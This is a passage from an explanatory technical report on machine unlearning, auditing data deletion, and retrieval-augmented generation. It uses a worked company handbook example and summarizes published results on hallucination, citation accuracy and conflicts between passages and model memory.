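To calibrate the score, they compared 30 models trained with the facts and 30 trained without them, and found that a score of 0.77 best separated the two groups. They then tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama model with about a billion weights, giving each method the settings that did best on other measures. Only AltPO and UNDIAL passed. AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, scored 0.816, and UNDIAL, which trains it on an altered version of its own predictions, scored 0.871. NPO scored 0.619 and gradient difference scored 0.515. However, UNDIAL did very badly on tests of whether an outsider could detect that the model had trained on the removed data.

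Training the model to say "I don't know" scored 0.251. One such model scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but 0.025 on people's names. A phone number is more like a name than a yes-or-no answer, so the company shouldn't assume that a refusal means the number has been removed.

The main drawback is that the test needs a clean model, and a company that had one could use that model instead. Without one, Lee and colleagues could still rank unlearning methods in almost the same order, but they could no longer tell from a score how close a model was to complete removal. They also tested only short answers about invented authors. Even a score of 1 shows only that the original model can't use the vectors, and someone might still be able to recover the fact another way.

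### Working out a deleted fact from others

A model can lose a fact completely and still contain enough to work it out. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented family. Someone removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. But the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Under the family rules in the test, Wyatt must be Camila's child. (In real life, he could be her stepson.)

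To prevent the deduction, unlearning has to remove at least one of those two facts as well. Wu and colleagues look for the smallest sets of facts whose removal would block every such route, meaning sets from which nothing can be left out. If $S$ is one of these sets and $R$ is what the method actually removed, then

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|R \cap S|}{|S|}$$

using whichever set gives the highest result. If $S$ contains the fact about Camila's child and the fact about Wyatt's father, a method that removes only the first has a recall of 0.5. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of facts outside $S$ that the model keeps.

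Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 other facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. None of the four unlearning methods they tested reached both 80% recall and 80% accuracy on any model. The best result at 80% recall came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts. Losing nearly a quarter of them is a lot of damage from removing one relationship. Adding a retain set might have helped, but they did not test that.

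This test catches a failure that the others miss, but it still counts a fact as removed when the model stops answering a direct question about it. Some of the "removed" facts may therefore only be hidden.

Nobody can deduce the former employee's phone number, but someone could deduce the home address if the model still knows that the employee hosted last year's staff party and that the party was at 12 Mill Lane. The company should search the old handbook and its generated texts for such connections before deciding what to remove.

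### Giving someone else evidence of deletion

The former employee may also want evidence but can't examine the weights. A common form of evidence is a membership test, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether a text was in its training data. The usual score is the chance that the test rates a removed text as more likely to be training data than a comparison text. Developers often treat a score near 0.5 as a sign of successful deletion.

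A test of whether a fact is gone can be wrong in either direction. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested models retrained without the removed records. On one benchmark these models scored close to 0.5, as expected. On another, the score was as low as 0.122, so the test would have rejected a model that had never trained on the records. In one case, choosing more suitable comparison texts raised the score from 0.257 to 0.523. A score near 0.5 is therefore meaningful only if a properly retrained model would also score near 0.5.

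Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose an audit that the model's provider runs. The provider compares how probable the original and unlearned models find each text $y$ with $n$ tokens:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right]$$

If $G$ is large for the removed texts and near zero for the others, the provider can show that it treated the two groups differently. None of the eleven tested unlearning methods did well on this audit while also forgetting the removed texts, keeping other knowledge and hiding from outsiders what had been removed.

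Their solution has two parts. First, they train the unlearned model further until $G$ is about 6 for the removed texts, which makes the tokens in those texts about 400 times less probable on average. Second, they have the original model draft each answer and use the unlearned model to detect and reject drafts that contain removed facts. On a dataset of invented authors, the method brought average audit scores close to perfect. On news articles, it also rejected many legitimate answers.

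The audit can show that the provider acted on a request, but not that it erased anything. In this system the original model, with all its knowledge, still answers customers, so a former employee who received a perfect audit score should still ask which model is in use. The unlearned model also retains a trace of the data, because the large gap identifies exactly which texts the provider tried to remove. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone with either model's weights might use the gap to recover the data, and they warn against using the method for models with public weights.

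### Testing for the phone number

If the company is also removing the home numbers of current staff, it can adapt Deeb and Roger's test. If it removes 200 people's numbers, for example, it can retrain a copy of the model on 160 of them and test the other 40, including the former employee's. For each of the 40, it can then compare the probability of the real number with the probabilities of 999 invented numbers with the same area code. By chance, a real number would rank in the top ten about 1% of the time, which is an average of 0.4 people in 40. If five people's real numbers rank that high, the model almost certainly still holds some of the numbers. Real numbers clustered at the bottom of the ranking are also a bad sign, because they suggest that unlearning made them distinguishable from the invented ones by lowering their probability.

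It should run the same test on the version of the model from before the handbook training, if it has one, to check that the numbers have no pattern the model could learn. It should then delete the retrained copies, because they may give out the numbers. Later fine-tuning on any questions about contact details is a reason to repeat the test.

The cleanest deletion result comes from models that keep most facts outside their weights. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) studied models designed to look facts up in a database. They deleted facts from the database, then tested the models with the lookup on and off. The models almost never gave the deleted answers with the lookup off, but with it on they still answered 0.7 to 13.6% of the questions correctly, depending on the database, mostly because the search found similar entries that had not been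 deleted.

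## Supplying facts by retrieval

Raeesi and Roed's models needed special training to look facts up in a database. RAG works with an ordinary chat model, as long as the software can find the right handbook page for each question.

### From a question to a prompt

The company first prepares the documents:

1. Split each document into chunks, usually a paragraph or two long.
2. Run each chunk through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector (an embedding). Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
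3. Store each vector in an index, with the chunk's text and source.

Then the software does the following for each question:

4. Turn the question into a vector in the same way.
5. Score every chunk against the question and take the $K$ chunks with the highest scores.
6. Optionally, rerank them. A slower model takes the question and each chunk together and puts the chunks in a better order.
7. Build a prompt from the best chunks, the question and an instruction.

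The score in step 5 is usually a dot product. If $\mathbf{q}(x)$ is the vector for question $x$ and $\mathbf{d}(z)$ is the vector for chunk $z$, then

$$s(x,z) = \mathbf{q}(x)^\top \mathbf{d}(z) = \sum_i q_i d_i$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a customer asks "How long do I have to send back a jacket?" and the embedding model gives the question the vector (0.9, 0.4, 0.1):

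| Handbook passage | Vector | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Customers may claim a refund within 14 days. | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.81 + 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.96 |
| The company repairs electrical goods free of charge for 26 months. | (0.5, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.45 + 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.80 |
| Gift cards expire after 24 months. | (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.48 |

With $K = 2$, the prompt would contain the refund and repair passages. The refund passage comes first even though it shares no important words with the question.

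The instruction can be very short. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) used "Answer only using the provided context" and told the model to output "NONE" if the context was insufficient. A model may still not follow such instructions.

### Training the search and the model together

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and combined a search model with BART, a language model with 400 million weights. Their system answered from each retrieved chunk separately and then averaged the results:

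$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}K} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z), \qquad p(z \mid x) \propto e^{s(x,z)}$$

In the example, the refund and repair passages get weights of about 0.54 and 0.46. If BART gives "14 days" a probability of 0.9 with the refund passage and 0.1 with the repair passage, the overall probability is 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.1, or about 0.53. Training on the right answer raises this probability, partly by giving more weight to the passage that helped. The search model can therefore improve without anyone labelling the right passage for each question.

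Lewis and colleagues trained BART together with the part of the search model that embeds questions. They did not train the part that embeds documents, because each change to it would have meant re-embedding the whole collection. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system answered 44.0% of the questions exactly right, compared with 41.2% when they froze the search model and trained only BART.

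Many later systems, including Bennani and Moslonka's, skip this joint training and give the passages to an unchanged chat model. The company can then use a model whose weights it can't access, and can switch models without preparing the documents again.

### Splitting the documents

If chunks are too small, the answer may be lost before any search takes place. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split Wikipedia passages into chunks of various sizes and discarded leftovers of 20 tokens or fewer. With 80-token chunks, this removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions, compared with 3 at 140 tokens. In a handbook, a small chunk might also separate the refund rule from its exceptions, so that the model promises a refund on sale goods that the company does not take back. If a chunk is too large, its single vector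 represents several rules, and the refund rule may not rank highly for a question about refunds.

Bennani and Moslonka recommend chunks of 150 to 300 tokens that never split a sentence. In their tests, this worked as well as grouping sentences by meaning, which needs more computation, at least until the retrieved text exceeded about 5,000 tokens. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 20% made the index a quarter larger with no measurable benefit. However, they tested only one search method, and *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) predicts that overlap will help. It also describes a compromise in which the software searches small chunks but gives the model the larger chunk around each match. This should suit a handbook, where the exception to a rule is often in the next sentence.

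Chunks also lose information about the document they came from, which is a serious problem when documents are alike. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 362 non-disclosure agreements that differed in little more than names and dates. Over 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong agreement. Starting each chunk with a summary of its source document, about 150 characters long, greatly reduced these errors across four kinds of legal document, although many remained for the non-disclosure agreements.

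If one edition of a handbook says "within 30 days" and another says "within 14 days", the two rules will have almost the same vector, so a search of an index containing both editions may well return the old rule. The company should remove the old edition, or label every chunk with its edition if staff still need both.

### Keywords or embeddings

Keyword search is the older alternative to embeddings. The usual formula, BM25, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Keyword search finds product codes and names well, but it may miss a passage about refunds when a customer writes "send back".

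Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) demonstrated both weaknesses in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They wrote 50,000 short documents listing things that people like, and asked questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models found less than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. When the researchers replaced the words in a smaller set of documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89% and a leading embedding model's by 39%.

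They also proved that embeddings of a given length can't represent every possible set of results. Suppose that for any $k$ of $n$ documents there must be a question that scores those $k$ above all the others by a margin of at least $2\gamma$. If all the vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With a margin of 0.2, sets of 100 documents from a million need at least 425 dimensions, but sets of 10 from 100 need only 13. A handbook is therefore far from the limit. The proof also doesn't fully explain the poor scores, because embedding models did poorly even on a 46-document version of the test that 12 dimensions can represent. Lists of unrelated items may be hard to summarize in one vector.

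Search systems differ less on realistic documents. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them on 4,980 questions about intelligence reports, which were divided into 55,353 chunks. Every system had the right report among its top ten results at least 93% of the time. Finding the right chunk was harder, and BM25 did about as well as the best embedding models. However, the comparison favors BM25, because it was part of the system that selected the passages for the reference answers. Among the embedding models, an open one with 568 million weights matched one with 8 billion and beat all three commercial services, which is a more useful result for a company choosing a model.

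The company can also run both searches and merge the rankings, as Solopova and colleagues did when building their benchmark. Their method scores each chunk by adding $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ from each list. A chunk that comes second in both lists scores 2/62, or 0.0323, and beats one that comes first in one and fifth in the other, which scores 0.0318. This is a sensible default for a handbook, since customers will ask about both "model KT-40" and "the thing that boils water".

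### How many passages to include

With a larger $K$, the right passage is more likely to be in the prompt, but so is irrelevant text. When Muthyam raised $K$ from 2 to 5, the search found the right source for 83.4% of questions, up from 72.6%. Answer quality peaked at $K = 3$ and then fell by about a fifth. The drop would probably be smaller with current models, because Muthyam used a small, old model that could take only 512 tokens, and the prompts at $K = 5$ averaged 470.

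Bennani and Moslonka found a much gentler decline with a newer 8-billion-weight model. The quality of its answers held steady up to about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text and was 4 to 5% lower at 10,000. The model answered "NONE" more often when it had less text, to about 30% of questions with 500 tokens and 11% with 10,000. For the handbook, ten chunks of 250 tokens would be a reasonable starting point.

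Reranking lets the software search widely and still keep the prompt short, for example by finding 50 chunks and passing on the best ten. A reranker can't recover a passage that the original search missed, and it helps only if it adds information that the search lacked. Muthyam's reranker used embedding similarity again and made little difference. By contrast, when Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents from their smaller test and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, it matched every question to the right documents. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two results.

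### How often the search is to blame

Estimates of how many wrong answers come from failed searches vary widely. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) examined 200 wrong answers and found that in 149 of them (74.5%), the search had returned no document with the necessary evidence. Attributing errors to the search favors the paper's own method, which selects among documents after that step. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) also examined 200 wrong answers and attributed 32.5% to failed searches. In another 31.0%, the model had the right evidence and still gave a wrong answer. On simple trivia questions, failed searches caused 47% of the errors.

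These are shares of the errors, not of all questions. If a system answers 90% of questions correctly and the search causes half of its errors, the search causes a wrong answer to one question in 20.

*Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that when the first search with a rewritten question failed, later attempts usually failed too, because the new wording led back to the same part of the index. Searches also failed more often in a larger index.

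The company should save the retrieved passages with every answer. If the chatbot gives the wrong refund period and the refund passage is missing from the prompt, the company needs to fix the chunks or the search. If the passage is there, changing the search is unlikely to help.

### Letting the model run the search

Some questions need more than one search. The answer to "Can I return a toaster I bought with a gift card?" may depend on three separate rules. In agentic search, the model writes its own queries, uses the results to decide what to look for next, and answers when it has enough evidence.

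*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a difficult test of this, with 830 questions and 100,195 web documents. Each question combines several clues and needs about six documents on average. With the full question as a single query, the best embedding model found only 14.5% of the necessary documents in its top five results. GPT-5, using the same embedding model and about 22 searches per question, found 79.0% of them and answered 70.1% of the questions correctly. The older GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% when it had to search but 93.5% when its prompt contained all the necessary documents, so finding the evidence was much harder for it than using it.

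*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) used the same questions to test whether keyword search is good enough when a strong model writes the queries. The model could run a search, browse further down the results, or open a document. With GPT-5.5 and BM25 keyword search, the system answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, more than any of the embedding-based systems in the comparison. On 100 of the questions, adjusting BM25's settings for long documents raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%.

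The remaining weakness in this system was mostly in how the model used its search results. GPT-5.5's searches returned 94.7% of the necessary documents, but it opened or cited only 58.9%. Some models also persisted with a wrong guess. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, often kept searching for the same mistaken candidate, while GPT-5.5 went back to the original clues.

Letting the model open whole documents seems to help. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6% in Chen and colleagues' tests, and *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) also found that this improved accuracy, even though the model searched less. Agents can also work without an index by searching the original files with ordinary terminal commands, as they do in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026). This might be the simplest arrangement for a company with a few dozen documents.

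The main drawbacks are cost and delay. Hsu and colleagues paid about 35 cents per question with GPT-5.5, or 3.5 cents with a DeepSeek model that scored 68.1%, and allowed up to five minutes for each. Most questions about refunds need only one search, so the company could use the agent only for questions the ordinary system can't answer.

### Putting the whole handbook in the prompt

The company may not need a search, because the handbook is about 20,000 tokens and fits easily in the prompt of a current leading model. With the whole handbook in the prompt, nothing is lost to bad chunks or poor ranking, and the model can combine rules from different chapters.

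Weller and colleagues' test with Gemini is encouraging, but it used only 46 short documents and very simple questions. Bennani and Moslonka's results suggest that irrelevant text does some harm, at least with a small model. The company can easily compare the two approaches on its own test questions.

A whole handbook also costs more to process. At 10,000 questions a month, the handbook would add 200 million tokens to the prompts, compared with 25 million for ten retrieved chunks per question. Many providers charge less for text that repeats from one prompt to the next, which reduces the difference in cost if the handbook always comes first. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, 82 to 90% of tokens qualified as repeats.

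Larger collections still need to be searched. Chen and colleagues' documents average 5,179 words, and the whole collection has over 500 million. For 50 of their 830 questions, even the relevant documents were too long for Qwen3-32B, one of the models they tested.

### Changing a fact

To change the refund period, the company edits the handbook page and replaces the old page's chunks in the index with newly embedded chunks from the edited page. This takes no training, and the company can reverse it by restoring the old page.

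Lewis and colleagues tested this kind of update on a larger scale by swapping a 2016 copy of Wikipedia for a 2018 one. They asked about 82 positions, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holder had changed between those years:

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Wikipedia | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 Wikipedia | 12% | 68% |

The weights never changed, but the answers mostly followed the index. Even with the matching index, about three in ten answers were wrong, so a correct document does not guarantee a correct answer.

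Editing one page also leaves every other document unchanged. If a page of worked examples still gives 2 April as the last day to return a lamp bought on 3 March, the search may find that page instead. The company should look for other copies of the old rule, including in email templates and any summaries it has added to chunks. These are much easier to find than everything that depends on a fact inside a model, because people can search and read the documents.

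Some systems store each fact only once. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) trains models to query a database of facts while generating text, so a change to one entry takes effect immediately. The output also marks which facts came from the database. However, the model must be fine-tuned to make these queries.

### Deleting a fact

To delete the former employee's details, the company removes the page, its chunks and their entries in every index. It should also remove copies in saved prompts, cached answers and backups. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 270 deletion trials across five vector databases, the usual software for storing embeddings. After deletion, the record never appeared in the top 40 results.

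Mukkuzhi and colleagues argue that many vector databases do not fully delete a record because of the way they search. To avoid comparing a question with every vector, the database links each vector to its near neighbours and follows the links towards the best match. Adding a record changes the links around it, and deleting the record does not restore the old ones. They report that the average vector of the top five results shifted more when they deleted a target record than when they deleted a similar one.

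This is weak evidence of a lasting trace. The target was the top result before its deletion, so removing it had to change the top five, while the similar record was already outside the top five. The shift remained after the index was rebuilt, as one would expect if the record's absence had caused it. A more practical concern is that the deleted data may remain in the database's files for a time, so the company should check when the software erases it.

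Deleting a document from the store does not change the model's weights, so a model that learned a phone number in training may still give it. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten (2025)* describes retrieval as a way to simulate forgetting without changing the model. Among Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% correctly. KARLA is designed to use the weights when a lookup fails.

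The company should therefore use retrieval with a version of the model it never trained on the handbook or old chat logs. Deleting every stored copy of the number then removes it from the whole system, unless it was already in the developer's training data.

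## Keeping answers to the supplied sources

Even if the search finds the right handbook page, and the prompt contains both the 14-day refund rule and the instruction "Answer only from the passages below", the chatbot could still tell the customer that the rule is 30 days. It could also add that refunds arrive within five working days, which none of the passages mention. In this section, a hallucination is a statement that the supplied passages do not support, so the five-day claim would count as one even if it were true.

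### Why an instruction is not a guarantee

An instruction in a prompt can't restrict a model to the supplied sources the way a database query can be restricted to one table. The model processes the instruction as more text, and it still calculates the probability of every word in the answer using the weights that hold the 30-day rule. The instruction can make "14" much more probable without ruling out "30".

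Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMem*, suggest one way in which a passage can lose influence. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens in the prompt. If $S_K$ adds up how strongly the passage's tokens match the current query and $S_X$ does the same for the other tokens, the passage's share is

$$A_K = \frac{S_K}{S_K + S_X}$$

If both sums are 2, the passage gets half of the attention. If strong associations among the question's own words raise $S_X$ to 8, the passage gets a fifth. This can explain why a model neglects the passage, but not where the 30-day figure comes from, since that figure is not in the prompt. The feed-forward layers may supply it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites experiments in which those layers overwrote information from the passage with stored knowledge.

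Some researchers have looked for attention heads that favour the passage and others that favour memory, hoping to strengthen the first kind. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads can switch roles when the conflict between passage and memory changes slightly, so adjusting one head is not a dependable fix.

Models do sometimes follow the instruction completely. In an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model received three true but irrelevant passages with each question and was told to answer only from them. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. When the passages came from an ordinary search, the model was about six points less accurate than with no passages, because it declined whenever the search failed to find the answer. A company that wants answers only from its handbook should accept this loss of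 accuracy.

Instructions to ignore the passages can fail too. Jeripity Venkata cites a result from *Task Matters* (2025) on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge.

### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

The best-known early test is from Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and asked six models each question without a document. Then they supplied a document containing the answer, either unchanged or altered by anything from a small amount to an absurd one. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that followed the passage, followed memory, or did neither:

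| Model | Memory right, passage wrong | Memory wrong, passage right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 / 58.5 / 10.2 | 90.1 / 4.2 / 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 / 43.6 / 16.3 | 88.1 / 5.1 / 6.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 / 38.8 / 12.2 | 86.0 / 7.4 / 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 / 32.7 / 6.5 | 90.3 / 4.1 / 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 / 23.7 / 13.7 | 84.1 / 5.7 / 10.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9 / 20.8 / 26.3 | 79.3 / 4.1 / 16.6 |

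Some of the answers that matched neither the model's memory nor the document look like a blend of the two. For example, GPT-4o dated one politician's appointment to 1975 from memory, but to 1977 when the document gave 1987.

Wu and colleagues count following a wrong passage as an error, which makes Claude Opus the best of the six models. For the company, the handbook is right by definition, so a model that overrules a passage from memory is a liability. By that standard, Claude Opus did worst in the first column. However, the alterations there were often extreme compared with a change from 30 days to 14. Models followed a passage less often the further it departed from their own answer and the more confident they were in that answer.

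Extra documents also weakened the passage's influence. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the prompt, GPT-4o followed a wrong passage 38% of the time, down from 58%, and mostly answered from memory instead. When the passage was right and its memory was wrong, it still followed the passage 87% of the time.

Newer models follow a single supplied passage far more readily. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions about subjects ranging from obscure to famous and put one confident false sentence before each, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The false sentences were short, plausible and right beside the question, so it isn't clear how much of the difference from *ClashEval* is due to better models.

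The rate fell in a second version, in which each model answered from memory before receiving the false sentence with a note that a new source disagreed. Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The same thing can happen with a chatbot that tells a customer "30 days" in its first reply and searches the handbook only when the customer objects, so the company should make it search before the first reply.

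In this second version, famous facts were harder to override than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence 84.6% of the time for the least popular subjects and 53.8% for the most popular. How often editors had revised the subject's Wikidata entry made no difference. That seems to conflict with *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which reports that models are least likely to follow supplied text about facts that change over time or are in dispute. But the 450 questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, so they couldn't test this well. If that paper's finding holds for handbooks, retrieval will be less reliable for facts that change, which are largely what companies use it for.

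Small open models can follow supplied passages much less often than these results suggest. Yu and colleagues gave five of them, with 4 to 14 billion weights, passages that supported wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. With ordinary retrieval, the models followed the passage on 19 to 33% of school science questions and 45 to 61% of medical ones. The models reasoned before answering. Yu and colleagues had also compressed each passage to 64 tokens, which may have made it less convincing than a full page.

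A model can also give both the source's answer and the one it learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a date or number everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5 14B gave both values and warned that the source looked wrong. Smaller Qwen models almost never did this. The warning is useful when the source is wrong. But when the source is right, a customer who reads "the handbook gives 14 days, although the correct period is 30" will probably assume they have 30 days and could miss the deadline.

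The company can run the same test on its own chatbot. It can change the refund period to 17 days on every page in a private copy of the index, ask its usual questions, and count the answers that still give 14 or 30. An unusual figure like 17 works better than the real one because a model can produce 14 without using the page.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. If a customer asks how long a refund takes to arrive, the search will probably return the rule about claiming within 14 days, which doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain enough information for a definitive and plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. Software can apply this definition while a customer is waiting, because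 it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Contradictory passages are insufficient unless something in them settles the contradiction. This is another reason to label each handbook passage with its edition.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether the supplied passages contained enough information to answer a question. Its classifications matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then used it to classify questions from three standard datasets. In one dataset, whose questions require combining several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of them.

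Models often answered anyway. Adding retrieved passages even made them less willing to decline:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages did answer many of the questions. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passage at all makes a model more confident. Fine-tuning probably contributes too, by getting models into the habit of answering.

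Leading models also correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions whose passages didn't contain enough information. Some answers came from pre-training, some combined pre-training with partial information in the passages, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. A general trivia test would count these as successes, but for the company they are unsupported answers that happened to be true. The model would have been just as likely to give them if the handbook had a different rule.

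### A test of commercial legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025) is the most thorough public test of finished products. It covers three tools that search a legal database and have a language model write the answer: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research (on Westlaw) and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The vendors had claimed that retrieval let their tools avoid hallucinations or deliver "hallucination-free" citations.

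The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, so that they couldn't pick ones the tools happened to fail:

- 80 on general legal research, including bar exam questions;
- 70 on law that varies by place or has changed, such as overturned cases;
- 22 with a false premise;
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

They ran them between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources for its main claims. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source. It was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. This definition of hallucination is broader than this section's, because it also includes answers that faithfully repeat an overruled case. A fourth person, who graded 48 answers separately, agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the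 time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 with no database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), so retrieval probably helped. But Ask Practical Law AI's 17% rate was low mainly because it often didn't answer. Only 37% of its answers were complete, and 46% of those contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error.

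Many of the errors would be hard to spot without opening the source. Westlaw reported a Supreme Court decision as holding the opposite of what it held, and attributed a defendant's policy to the court. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. Ask Practical Law AI explained when the "undue burden" test applies to abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had abandoned the test in 2022 and the title of one cited article mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. The model may have relied on its training instead of the source, but outsiders can't confirm this because the tools are closed.

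Magesh and colleagues compared the wrong answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Failure to find the right passage contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. In 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, the model reasoned badly, often from relevant documents, so a better search would have done little to prevent them.

The vendors raised several objections. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the first version of the study quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", but tested a different product from the one the executive was discussing. The complaint about the quotation was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the executive's product, and when it granted access, that product did worse than the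 one first tested.

Thomson Reuters also replied that its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements, showed about 90% accuracy on questions like those its customers ask. Even at that rate, about one answer in ten is inaccurate. The company suggested that the study included kinds of question its customers rarely or never ask, which could explain part of the gap. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose hard questions and were not estimating the error rate in everyday use.

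LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the researchers had not contacted it and its own data suggested a much lower rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company said it promises real linked citations, "not perfection". The Wilgarten answer would satisfy that promise, since the case it cited exists.

The vendors have changed their products since 2024, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to today's versions. The results do show that retrieval from a well-maintained collection was not enough to prevent hallucinations, and that a vendor's definition of "hallucination" can exclude most of them.

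### Citations for each claim

The usual first safeguard is to make the model cite a passage for every claim so that a reader can check the answer. But the same weights generate both the claim and the citation, so the model can cite a passage for a claim that came from its training data instead.

Abbas and colleagues measured how often models answer from memory instead of from the supplied passages. They replaced a value in every passage, so a model that still gave the original value must have taken it from memory. In Qwen2.5 models, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion weights to 13.3% at 14 billion. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89 to 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages. All the citations for claims from memory pointed to text that gave a different value or none.

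The rates depended on how implausible the replacement was. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only 2 to 5 years instead of 18 to 40, the rate for Qwen2.5 14B fell from 13.3% to 8.5%. The number of passages made no difference, but worked examples in the prompt did. One model's rate was 5.4% with no examples and 12.6% with four, so the company should test whether its prompt works better without them.

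A simple program can check cited figures by looking for each number in the cited passage. The cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5 7B made from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims it took from the passages. The program would reject "30 days" when the page gives only 14. It would also reject "17 March" as the last day to return a lamp, because the model had to calculate that date, so the company would need to calculate deadlines separately.

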